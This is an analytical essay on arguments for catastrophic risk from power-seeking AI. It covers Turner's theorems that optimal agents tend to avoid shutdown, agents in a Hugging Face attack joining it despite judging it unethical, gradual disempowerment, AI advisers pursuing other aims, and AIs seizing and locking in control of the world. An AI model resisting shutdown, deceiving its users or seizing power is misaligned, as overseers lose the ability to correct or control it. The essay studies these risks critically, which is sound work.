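Carlsmith's case for the risk from power-seeking AI does not assume that AI systems maximize expected utility. He worries about systems that are better than the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering or persuasion. These systems also plan, using a model of the world to choose actions that serve their objectives. They are strategically aware, meaning their model represents fairly accurately what would happen if they gained or lost power over people. A system can have all these properties even if its preferences, like people's, are incomplete, somewhat inconsistent or limited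 to a few matters.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates Carlsmith's argument as six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned versions will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
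5. This will grow into the complete disempowerment of humanity, the loss of its ability to steer its own future.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe.

None of these claims involves expected utility, and we can explain what the agents that attacked Hugging Face did without supposing that they were maximizing anything on one consistent scale. But one episode is far from enough to support the fourth claim, which needs a general reason to expect planning systems to seek power. Some mathematical results offer such a reason.

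### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models the world as a finite set of states. At each step the agent acts and moves to a new state, and a reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most reward possible. The power of a state is, roughly, how much reward the agent can collect from there, on average across many reward functions.

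For example, suppose each final state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. If an agent can reach only one final state, its expected reward is ½. If it can choose the better of two, the expected reward is ⅔, and with nine it is 9/10. Having more options therefore raises the expected reward even before anyone knows the agent's goal.

Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and in particular to avoid being shut down. The proof starts with any reward function under which shutting down is best and swaps the reward for shutting down with the reward for some outcome that the agent can reach only by staying on, which makes staying on best. Every reward function that favours shutdown can therefore be paired with at least one that favours staying on. In Pac-Man, a player that runs into a ghost is left with a single "game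 over" state, while a player that survives can reach thousands of others, so most reward functions favour survival even if they have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

This result still assumes a perfect maximizer, which is the assumption in doubt. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that a much looser condition is enough. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its goal can change the outcome it picks. Suppose that each goal that leads it to shut down has *n* distinct rearrangements that lead it to stay on, and that no two of these goals share a rearrangement. Then goals that lead it to stay on outnumber goals that lead it to shut down by at least *n* to one. A rule that always shuts down, whatever the goal, isn't retargetable.

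The condition covers agents that always pick the best outcome, agents that usually pick better ones, agents that take the best of a few randomly chosen options, and even agents that always pick the worst one. It also covers satisficers, which settle for anything good enough.

As a small example of the counting, suppose an AI gets outcome A if it shuts down and can bring about either B or C if it stays on. Its goal ranks the three outcomes, and every ranking is equally likely. The table gives the chance that it stays on.

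| Ranking, best first | Picks the best outcome | Picks at random from the top two |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0% | 50% |
| A, C, B | 0% | 50% |
| B, A, C | 100% | 50% |
| C, A, B | 100% | 50% |
| B, C, A | 100% | 100% |
| C, B, A | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 67% | 67% |

The averages are equal because the rankings are random, so any rule that uses only the ranking picks each of the three outcomes a third of the time. Two of the three require the AI to stay on. An agent that ignored its goal and chose by rolling a die would also stay on two-thirds of the time. If 99 outcomes required staying on and one didn't, the figure would be 99%. The tendency therefore comes from the number of outcomes on each side, not from how hard the agent optimizes. That number depends on how the modeller counts outcomes, and treating B and C as a single outcome would lower the figure to one half.

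Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game where the player must get past deadly traps before finding much treasure. An older learning algorithm, DQN, explored so poorly that it never left the first room whatever the reward, so nobody could retarget it towards anything outside. A method that explores the whole level can learn to fetch a sword or a key, depending on which earns more. Developers want AI they can direct to many tasks, and on this argument the same flexibility makes power-seeking more common across the goals they might give it.

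### What random goals leave out

Developers don't choose goals by shuffling which outcomes are rewarded. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. They also warn that their theorems concern optimal policies in finite environments and don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

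Suppose that, in the example, training puts A at the top of the ranking 95% of the time, perhaps because developers have rewarded the AI for shutting down when asked, and otherwise leaves the ranking random. An agent that picks the best outcome then stays on only about 3% of the time. An agent that picks from the top two stays on about 51% of the time, because it treats its second choice as good enough. A less determined agent is therefore not always safer, because if developers have got the goal nearly right, settling for second best may make the agent more likely to disobey.

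In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow raises the same worry about training, that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have any of the other desires it could have had. But he sets this worry aside and assumes that desires are random, to see how much instrumental convergence would still follow. He asks whether an ideally rational agent with random desires would choose some options more often than chance.

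He finds three biases. The agent favours options that leave less to luck, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or resources as such, although in a particular decision one of these may also keep more choices open, as staying on does in the example. Even where there is a bias, it may make the agent only slightly more likely to choose an option than if it picked at random.

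Gallow separates the claim that power would be useful to an agent from the claim that seeking it would be rational. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't going to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. An AI that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for new technology or a hoard of resources, since acquiring them would delay the milk. Some people reply that gaining power would have only small downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so they are assuming something about its desires, which the orthogonality thesis is supposed to leave open.

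Philosophers also disagree about goal preservation, the one item on Bostrom's list that Gallow's results support. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time. If this is right, even the claim that AI would resist having its goals changed needs separate support.

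Thorstad accepts that power helps with many goals, but he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that a wide range of agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To support the argument for catastrophe, the power-seeking theorems would have to show that an AI has no comparable scruples. An AI that prefers staying on to shutting down may only want to finish its work.

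Thorstad makes a similar point about misalignment. An AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but not dangerous. A dangerous AI would either care far too little about human disempowerment or care so much about something else that enough of it would outweigh the harm. Thorstad thinks present evidence falls well short of showing that training will produce either. Many of the known failures come from very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they were meant to open. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

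This last piece of evidence is weak because a model's answer to a question shows only that it can recognize a wrong act. The agents in the Hugging Face attack recognized that the attack was unethical and joined it anyway. Thorstad's main point still holds. The theorems give a reason to expect AI systems to resist shutdown and keep options open if nobody trains them otherwise, but how far they would go depends on what else they value.

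### Systems with weaker goals

Grace doubts that useful AI systems have to be anything like maximizers. Calculating the best possible action is impossible in practice, so every real goal-directed system, including a person, falls short of maximization. She calls such systems pseudo-agents. They range from an ordinary thermostat, to one that also opens and closes the windows, to one that upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. She thinks a system could be very useful while being less of a maximizer than a human is. It might tidy a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". Those rules wouldn't make it invent new ways to tidy the house or try to become more consistent.

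Customers may prefer AI systems that don't maximize expected utility. If maximizers tend to do great damage when their goals are slightly wrong, they will also do lesser damage that their owners notice. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. Grace expects the market to favour systems that achieve much of what users want without side effects bad enough to outweigh the benefit. She adds that these systems would probably still have more agency than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the users.

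In the world she imagines, one AI tries to make Walmart profitable, another tries to win an election for the Democratic Party, and others direct traffic. They make plans and forecast how markets will move, but they don't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because their designers didn't give them that kind of behaviour.

The strongest reply to Grace depends on how fast takeoff is. An AI that quickly rewrote itself many times would stop only when it saw nothing left to fix, and inconsistent preferences would be an obvious flaw. If AI instead improves gradually, as developers build new versions and customers choose between them, what customers trust has much more influence on how ambitious the systems are. Without fast takeoff, there is therefore less reason to expect maximizers.

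Gradual progress doesn't guarantee weak goals, however. Grace also describes a future in which most demand is for systems that turn an input into an output without pursuing any goal. That future looked more likely when she wrote in 2022 than it does in 2026, now that companies sell agents that work alone for hours. Competition rewards companies whose agents need less supervision, and supervision helps keep a system's goals narrow.

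### When people supply the goals

The argument can work even if the AI has no goals of its own. Suppose a system is extraordinarily good at breaking into computers, analysing strategy and influencing people, but forms no plans. People inside a state intelligence agency could decide which foreign governments it should infiltrate, which services to make other countries dependent on, and when to act or wait. They could also hide the work from anyone who might stop it. If they succeeded, nearly everyone else would lose control of the future.

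People already use tools that can't plan to carry out their own plans. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no aims, but its builders prepared it for years. People could use AI in much the same way across many more areas at once. The danger could also arise without a conspiracy, if an institution with weak oversight kept extending a system's uses until nobody outside the institution could restrain it.

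This version requires less of the AI, so the danger might come sooner. Solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger, because systems that do exactly what their operators intend make it possible. But governments know more about dealing with dangerous people than with dangerous machines. They can restrict access to a system and investigate the people who use it. One person can direct only a limited number of systems, and messages between planners and machines leave traces. A small group would also need others to carry out or tolerate its plans, unless AI had replaced them. Adamczewski judged that deliberate misuse would rarely be existential in scale, which seems reasonable as long as would-be rulers still depend on the cooperation of many people.

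### How much an AI would risk for power

Suppose an AI can continue its present work or try to take control of the world, and people will delete it if it tries and fails. It values deletion at 0 and continuing at 1. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might value control at a million, since control would allow it to make vastly more of them. It does better to try if its chance of success is above one in a million. An AI that can already achieve most of what it wants might value control at 1.1, and it would try only if its chance were above about 91%. An AI that disliked ruling people enough to value control below 1 would never try.

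All three calculations use expected utility, so maximization alone doesn't determine which kind of AI to expect. The classical argument treated the paperclip maker as the normal case because it also assumed that most possible goals have no natural limit and that a capable AI pursues its goal without any competing concern. If we assume only that AI can plan and understands power, training could produce any of the three, and anyone making the argument has to show how often it produces each one.

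A few ambitious AI systems among many might be enough for a takeover if any of them could take control alone, but ambition would have to be common if a takeover needed hundreds of systems. A planning AI with modest aims might still join a takeover if success looked nearly certain, but the argument no longer gives a reason to expect unlimited ambition by default.

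## Loss of human influence without any AI takeover

Most routes to catastrophe described so far need AI systems that seek power, or people who use AI to seize it. Two accounts published since 2024 need neither, nor do they need fast takeoff, a single dominant AI, expected-utility maximization or superintelligence. In one, people lose influence because nobody needs their work any more. In the other, smaller harms from AI weaken society until a shock makes it collapse.

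### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin *Gradual Disempowerment* by asking why the economy, the state and culture serve people as well as they do. People control these systems partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, but the systems also depend on human labour and thought. Companies have to pay workers enough to keep them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Ideas spread through human minds, so a movement that ruined everyone who joined it would run out of members.

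If AI can do this work more cheaply, each system depends less on people, which weakens the incentive to serve them, even if nobody ever decides to stop. AI would also help companies and governments pursue whatever they already reward, including things most people don't want. Christiano's story about measures that replace goals has a similar outcome, but there the problem starts with how developers train the AI. Here an AI could do exactly what a company asks and still contribute to the loss of human influence.

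Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth and influence shrinks though they may live better than before, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer reliably meet their own needs.

### From wages to government policy

Suppose a country taxes all income at a flat 25%. Its people and companies earn €60 billion a year in wages and €40 billion in profit, rent and interest, so the government collects €25 billion. A training programme that raises wages by 5% brings in another €0.75 billion a year in tax, while a policy that raises income from capital by 5% brings in €0.5 billion. Even a finance minister who cares only about revenue therefore has a reason to want skilled, healthy, well-paid citizens.

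Now suppose AI takes over most of the work, total income doubles to €200 billion and wages fall to €20 billion. Tax revenue doubles too, but only a tenth of it comes from wages. The training programme now brings in €0.25 billion and the policy for capital €2.25 billion, nine times as much. The government could afford to support everyone, but it no longer gains much by doing so. If electricity is scarce, it will be tempted to supply data centres before homes.

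Citizens would also have fewer ways to press their demands. A strike does little damage when machines do the work, and automated police will not refuse to fire on a crowd. The companies that own the AI can spend more on lobbying and on media that present any restriction as backward. Voters may then choose governments that automate further, so changes in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.

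Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and often give their citizens little say. The comparison is reasonable, but a state's source of income doesn't by itself determine how it treats people. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. However, Norwegians kept working and paying tax, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a government hardly needs its citizens' labour.

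### Accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, many less severe disruptions interact and wear down society's ability to recover, until some event triggers a collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

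Her example is set in 2040, and no AI system in it is trying to take control. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people own over 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated news has made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and criminals hack household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy with crises at home and failing infrastructure to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

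Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without humanity losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. Greater connection explains why a collapse might spread everywhere, but not why people could never recover. People recovered from the worst disruption of the pandemic within a few years.

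*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both accounts under one heading, gradual loss of control. They share a slow build-up, but differ in most other ways:

| | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | AI replaces people's work and judgement | Several kinds of harm from AI make each other worse |
| What happens to institutions | They keep working, but serve people less | They weaken and then fail |
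| Shock at the end | Not needed | Sets off the collapse |
| End state | A functioning civilization that people don't steer | A ruined civilization |

Collapse and the loss of human influence may work against each other. A long blackout that disabled AI would make human labour valuable again, and a government that used AI to protect its power grid would be less likely to collapse but would depend less on its citizens.

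### The assumptions that remain

Gradual disempowerment drops a great deal of the classical argument, but it still relies on these assumptions:

- AI becomes cheap and capable enough to replace people in nearly all the work that companies, governments and culture depend on, including management and policing.
- These systems serve people largely because they need them, and laws, habits and concern for others are too weak to take the place of that need.
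- Companies and countries that hand decisions to AI gain an advantage over those that don't.
- AI systems don't reliably protect the interests of people in general, perhaps because they work for companies and governments.
- People who are losing influence fail to organise in time.

The first assumption requires broader abilities than a takeover through hacking or biological weapons would. Accumulative risk assumes instead that harms build up faster than people repair them and that the final collapse is irreversible. It doesn't require AI to replace nearly all human work.

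### Whether owners would keep control

If wages disappear, the income still goes to someone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that, unless AI systems can own property, it will go to the people who own the companies, chips and land. In the example, they receive €180 billion a year. Even if AI systems did earn wages, developers could keep running more copies until those wages barely covered the cost of the computing power, and governments could tax whatever was left. Shareholders can also go to court, where they can easily show that a dividend hasn't arrived, whereas consumers in Critch's story struggle to prove that companies are harming them.

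This argument suggests that a few people would end up with most of the power while everyone else lost theirs. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it is hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would also lose control if their AI did what they wanted. It guesses that this outcome is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

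David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, responds with historical examples in an interview with Wilbin. The English aristocracy owned the land and had political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. These are good examples of owners losing their position slowly and visibly. But the aristocrats were overtaken by other people, so the comparison explains only how today's elite might lose out, not how everyone would.

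AI systems could become owners of wealth themselves if the law changed to let them hold property and keep what they earned. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a co-author told a commenter that serious disempowerment seemed possible even if the commenter's assumptions mostly held, and expected the assumption about AI rights to fail first. The commenter still wanted a concrete account of how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why a politician wouldn't win by complaining that everyone is starving while the country builds gold statues to AI gods.

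*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to build the strongest scenario it can. About twenty AI companies compete, in several rival blocs. Their systems don't seek power, but they quietly use some resources for worthless ends of their own. People get used to this and adopt ideologies that justify it, because those who object deploy less AI and fall behind. Eventually owners can compete only by using systems that divert over 99% of what they produce. The author found this coherent but unlikely. The scenario relies on mildly misaligned AI, so the claim that every human would lose influence seems to need either some misalignment or a legal change that lets AI own property.

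In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit argues that critics answer a worry about one system by appealing to another. When he says that people will lose economic power, they reply that the state will redistribute wealth. When he says that the state will stop responding to people, they appeal to democratic culture, and when he says that culture will drift, they appeal to the economy or the state. Each answer is sensible, but the economy, the state and culture are all under the same strain, so they could fail together. He makes a good case that this could happen but doesn't show how likely it is.

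### Whether AI assistants could protect people

People might keep their influence with the help of AI that represents them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes truthful assistants that would warn leaders and citizens when they are about to lose control, and help rivals reach agreements. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigible AI, which lets its user correct it, would solve exactly this kind of problem.

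Kulveit replies that a large company or a government will build superhuman AI, after years in which weaker AI has already made people less important to that organisation. The AI may therefore put its developer's interests ahead of the user's when they conflict.

Competition might also put loyal AI at a disadvantage. Suppose one company tells its AI to make the company as powerful as possible, and another adds the condition that its directors must stay in charge. The first company may win because its AI has fewer constraints. But the condition need not slow the second company much, since its directors could let AI make every business decision and still keep the right to decide what happens to the profits. The outcome depends on whether people can let AI decide nearly everything and still overrule it.

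Even a loyal AI assistant is limited by what its user wants. A LessWrong commenter doubts that an AI designed to satisfy people's preferences would make them wiser. If someone doesn't want to cause trouble or question a cherished belief, their assistant may respect that wish until disaster happens.

Advice can also change the person who receives it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI that can only give advice and pursues something other than its user's interests, while the user's reliance on it changes over time. In this model, the safety of limiting an AI to advice depends on how that reliance develops, though the limit is usually considered a safety measure. The result is theoretical and concerns one person, not a society.

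*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed about 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for cases that might leave users with distorted beliefs, or with values or actions that were not really their own. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users tended to rate the worrying conversations more highly. That supports the fear that the market will not reward assistants for telling people unwelcome truths. The study offers little evidence on whether people are losing influence over governments or companies. It links its findings to that question only by arguing that if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the teams' work reflects human values less well, then more of the economy will reflect those values less well too.

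*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to expect assistants to improve. Gradual disempowerment would take years, during which millions of very capable AI systems could work on alignment. If they are trustworthy enough to make progress, each improvement should help with the next. If they sabotage the work instead, the danger is power-seeking AI, and gradual disempowerment is no longer a separate risk. Either way, a long period in which AI is only slightly misaligned becomes less likely. The expected improvement depends on companies choosing to build truthful assistants once they know how.

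### Whether the loss would be an existential catastrophe

People could lose a great deal of influence without suffering an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and have no realistic way of regaining it. Depending on AI meets neither condition by itself. People depend on electricity, for example, without being ruled by the power companies.

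Dependence could make the second condition easier to meet if people forget how to do the work. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After about three months of working with AI that points out possible growths, the doctors found precancerous growths in 21% fewer patients when working without it than they had before it arrived. The study compared periods before and after the AI arrived, so something else may have contributed to the drop. The paper also presents a mathematical model in which skills collapse suddenly once AI passes a certain level of ability, but doing a fifth of tasks without AI preserves most of those skills. The colonoscopy result makes some loss of skill believable, but the sudden collapse depends on the model's assumptions.

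Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's announcement of the paper, asks whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. Few people regret that industrialization reduced the aristocracy's influence. Whether the comparison works depends on who gains the power. The aristocracy's loss let many people shape their own lives, while power that passed to AI systems might serve nothing of value. If it passed to a few hundred owners, the result could be terribly unjust, but a later generation might still be able to undo it.

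### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He finds that they include the feedback that makes things worse but not the feedback that might stop it. People interpret what is happening to them and organise in response. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

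He also doubts that the loss would be global. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party has far more control over companies than the US government does. Outcomes could therefore vary widely, and a country that kept its people influential might serve as an example to others. Competition could work against this if such countries fell behind.

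Jedlička shows that a smooth slide is unlikely, but not that people would prevent the outcome. He acknowledges that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Resistance could also lead to violent conflict, which would bring society closer to the collapse Kasirzadeh describes. Its success also depends heavily on timing. Screenwriters could win concessions because studios still needed them, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people will have the most power to resist while the threat still looks distant.

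How long that period lasts depends on more than the speed of AI progress. In the economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), smooth improvement in AI can replace people either gradually or suddenly. If firms do best by mixing people and machines, they reduce the human share little by little, and workers can see the change coming. If firms do best with only people or only machines, those staffed by people can survive until machine production becomes slightly cheaper, then disappear from the industry all at once. Workers could then lose most of their bargaining power quickly, even if AI had improved gradually for years.

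## Whether the loss could be permanent without superintelligence

If people lost their influence over companies and governments but won it back a generation later, that would be a disaster but not an existential catastrophe, however badly they lived in the meantime, because humanity would still have its future. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) lists three ways humanity could lose that future permanently: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse that leaves people alive but without civilization, or an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilization survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

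In the classical argument, permanence follows almost automatically, because nobody could ever overthrow a superintelligence. Someone who argues that AI no smarter than the best humans could win control also has to explain how the AI would keep it, since humans have seized power many times and no group has kept it forever.

### What has ended past regimes

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), Will MacAskill responds to the view that almost nothing we do now, short of causing extinction, can affect the very distant future, since civilization has always been in flux. He argues that rulers have lost control of the future for reasons that technology could remove. They die, they can't choose what the next generation will value, and they can't build institutions that reliably pursue their goals after their deaths. They also face rebellions, foreign rivals, natural disasters, new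 inventions and their own mistakes.

Human-level AI would deal with some of these much better than others:

| What has ended regimes | What human-level AI would change |
|---|---|
| Death of the ruler | An AI ruler doesn't age. Human rulers still die, but an AI could go on enforcing their rules. |
| Disputed succession | A copy of the same AI can take over, so there is much less to dispute. |
| Revolt | It becomes much harder once AI does the work of soldiers and police, but remains possible while AI depends on human workers. |
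| Outside rivals | They remain, and they have AI too. |
| New technology | It probably becomes a greater threat, because AI speeds up research. |
| Drifting values | Stored copies preserve the original goals, but an AI that learns on the job can still change. |

MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have trained an AI to imitate his personality very closely. Every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could then have been a copy of him. In reality, Stalin died in 1953, and within three years his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, was denouncing him. The copies would have prevented that, and they wouldn't have mutinied. But they would still have faced the United States, so MacAskill says only that such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside it interfered.

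### Preserving an AI's goals

The mechanism that MacAskill describes in most detail comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. He quotes their definition, by which a feature of the world is locked in once its long-run future has become much less uncertain. Suppose a government that dominates the world wants to preserve its constitution forever. It trains a general AI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, and builds its robot soldiers and police to obey that AI in any dispute. It stores copies of the AI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many places. The AIs that do the daily work will learn and change, so the government periodically reloads the original and has it check whether their goals have changed. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever a court had to interpret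 the American constitution.

Keeping the AI's weights intact is the easy part. Suppose they take up 16 trillion bits, and each bit has a one in a billion chance of flipping in a year. A single copy would pick up about 16,000 errors a year. If the AI keeps three copies, compares them every year and resets each bit to the majority value, an error survives only when the same bit flips in two copies in the same year, which would happen about once in 20,000 years. With five copies, an error would survive about once in six trillion years. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so it wouldn't hold if a war or a saboteur reached every site.

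Keeping the saved original's authority is harder. After a century of new inventions, it would have to judge AIs that know a great deal it doesn't. It could study, but then it would change as well, and somebody would have to check it too. If the later AIs were also far more capable, the original would face the same problem people face now in supervising a system that may be able to deceive them. Reloading the original therefore works best when the world changes little, and human-level AI would speed up change.

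The mechanism also assumes that the government can give an AI exactly the goal it intends, so a dictator who wants AI to preserve his rule needs alignment to work, at least for his own purposes. Misaligned AIs that take over don't need anyone to have solved alignment, but they do need a way to keep their copies loyal to the same aims.

### The workers AI would still need

Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, proposes forecasting when an AI population will become self-sufficient, meaning that the AIs and their machines could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to maintain the power supply, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build the robots that do all this. Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to keep them running.

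The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has reported on robotics for years, disagrees with Cotra about how long AI will need humans. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation published by *Asterisk*, Cotra says AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance in the first 20 and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. He gives the example of sidewalk delivery robots, which six years ago seemed to work well and to be about to spread everywhere, but still haven't. He argues that a robot can do 99% of a job and still need someone nearby for the rest, so if a machine gets stuck in a Chilean mine, there has to be a person in Chile.

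Lee also doubts that the AIs would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and the textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers know isn't written down. Cotra expects AIs to have learned most of this by then, because automating chip production would be very profitable. She expects them to work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks they might bypass robots with some new technology closer to biology. Developing that technology would probably require AI well above human level, so this possibility can't support an argument that doesn't assume superintelligence.

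AIs could rule people while still depending on them. Lee thinks an AI could in principle run a whole society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace human workers, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. But depending on people would leave the AIs vulnerable to revolt. A strike by tens of millions of workers would threaten the AIs' survival and be very hard to prevent through surveillance. A few thousand workers would be much easier to bribe or coerce. So Cotra wants researchers to estimate how many people the AIs need and track the number as it falls.

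### Rival AIs and poor predictions

AIs might also come into conflict. Companies and states will have trained separate systems, and even copies of one system learn different things if they work in different places. One group of AIs might overthrow another, as human dynasties have done.

This would make any AI regime less stable, but it wouldn't necessarily help people. Chimpanzees have lived through the fall of many human empires, and humans still decide what happens to them. If the AIs that replace the current rulers are no more willing to share power with people, the human loss is permanent even though no regime is. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition of lock-in allows for this, because people's exclusion from power can be settled for the long run even if everything else keeps changing. Conflict between AIs would help people if one side needed human allies and had to offer them something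 lasting in return, which is more likely while AIs still depend on human workers.

Predictions that a political order will last have a poor record. The Nazis announced a thousand-year Reich, and it lasted twelve years. MacAskill answers that past flux doesn't imply flux forever, since a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot. The analogy does show that history could settle down, but not that it will soon, and people who thought it was about to settle in their own time have always been wrong. MacAskill thinks this time is different because he expects AI to drive explosive technological progress, so that within years or decades society would develop many of the inventions that could let people entrench their power. He therefore isn't defending the claim that AI stuck at human level could make a regime permanent.

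### Staying in power a little longer

A regime could secure its power in stages, without a plan for a million years at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can make itself very likely to survive for ten years, uses that time to secure the next 20, uses those to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity, and he thinks the point of no return might come well before anybody has the means to make power permanent.

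Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of being overthrown falls. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. With MacAskill's periods of 10, 20, 40 years and so on, a regime whose chance of falling is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one has about an 81% chance of never falling. If the chance stays at 10% in every period, the regime has a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, about 10,000 years, but is certain to fall eventually.

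Something has to keep lowering the risk. MacAskill suggests this could happen if technological surprises ended and either a single power had no rivals or weapons made defence far easier than attack. He also suggests that two rival countries could bind themselves with a treaty enforced by AIs, provided each could understand the other's AIs well enough to verify their goals. Human-level AI might help with the surveillance and the treaty. It wouldn't end technological surprises without a long period of further research, which would probably include work on better AI.

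### Building stronger AI after the takeover

Many people who think human-level AI could take control would reply that AI would need superintelligence only later, to make that control permanent. The AIs could take over at human level and then build much stronger systems, with nobody able to stop them. Cotra expects something like this, since she thinks a self-sufficient AI population would quickly train far more capable AI and set off an intelligence explosion.

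In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib doubts that AIs would be so eager, arguing that a stronger AI threatens a weaker one for the same reasons that it threatens people. He imagines an AI that makes paperclips and builds a more powerful system to collect steel for it. The new system starts taking apart its maker's hardware, and destroys its maker when the maker tries to switch it off. Giving the successor the same goal doesn't necessarily help. If the first AI's goal counts only the paperclips that it makes itself, a successor with a copy of that goal will count only its own and will treat its maker as a competitor for steel.

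Salib argues that whether an AI improves itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognizing that a misaligned successor would be dangerous, and aligning that successor. An AI that can improve itself but can't see the danger will go ahead, while one that sees the danger but can't yet align a successor will wait. Humans of ordinary intelligence can see the danger and still haven't solved alignment, so he predicts that AI progress will stall for a time at roughly human level if the choice is left to AIs.

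A commenter on *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* (KvmanThinking, 2025) doubts that AIs could avoid building successors that might not share their goals. The commenter argues that if 99 out of 100 agents refuse to build such a successor, the one that doesn't care will build it, and adds that a present-day agent told to speed up a piece of code would be very unlikely to ask whether the code might help to train a competitor. Salib anticipated the first point, and argues from work in algorithmic game theory that AIs may be better than people at cooperating to hold back.

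Salib's argument applies better after a takeover than before one. While companies are racing, people will order AIs to work on their successors whether or not the AIs like it. AIs that had already won, and had no serious rivals, could spend decades on alignment. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, Sable puts off making itself more intelligent for much the same reason.

The wait would give people time to regain control. But if the AIs built a superintelligence that turned against them and took control, it would probably be no better aligned with people than the AIs were. The AIs have to get alignment right for their own goals to survive, but people's loss of control can become permanent whether or not the AIs succeed.

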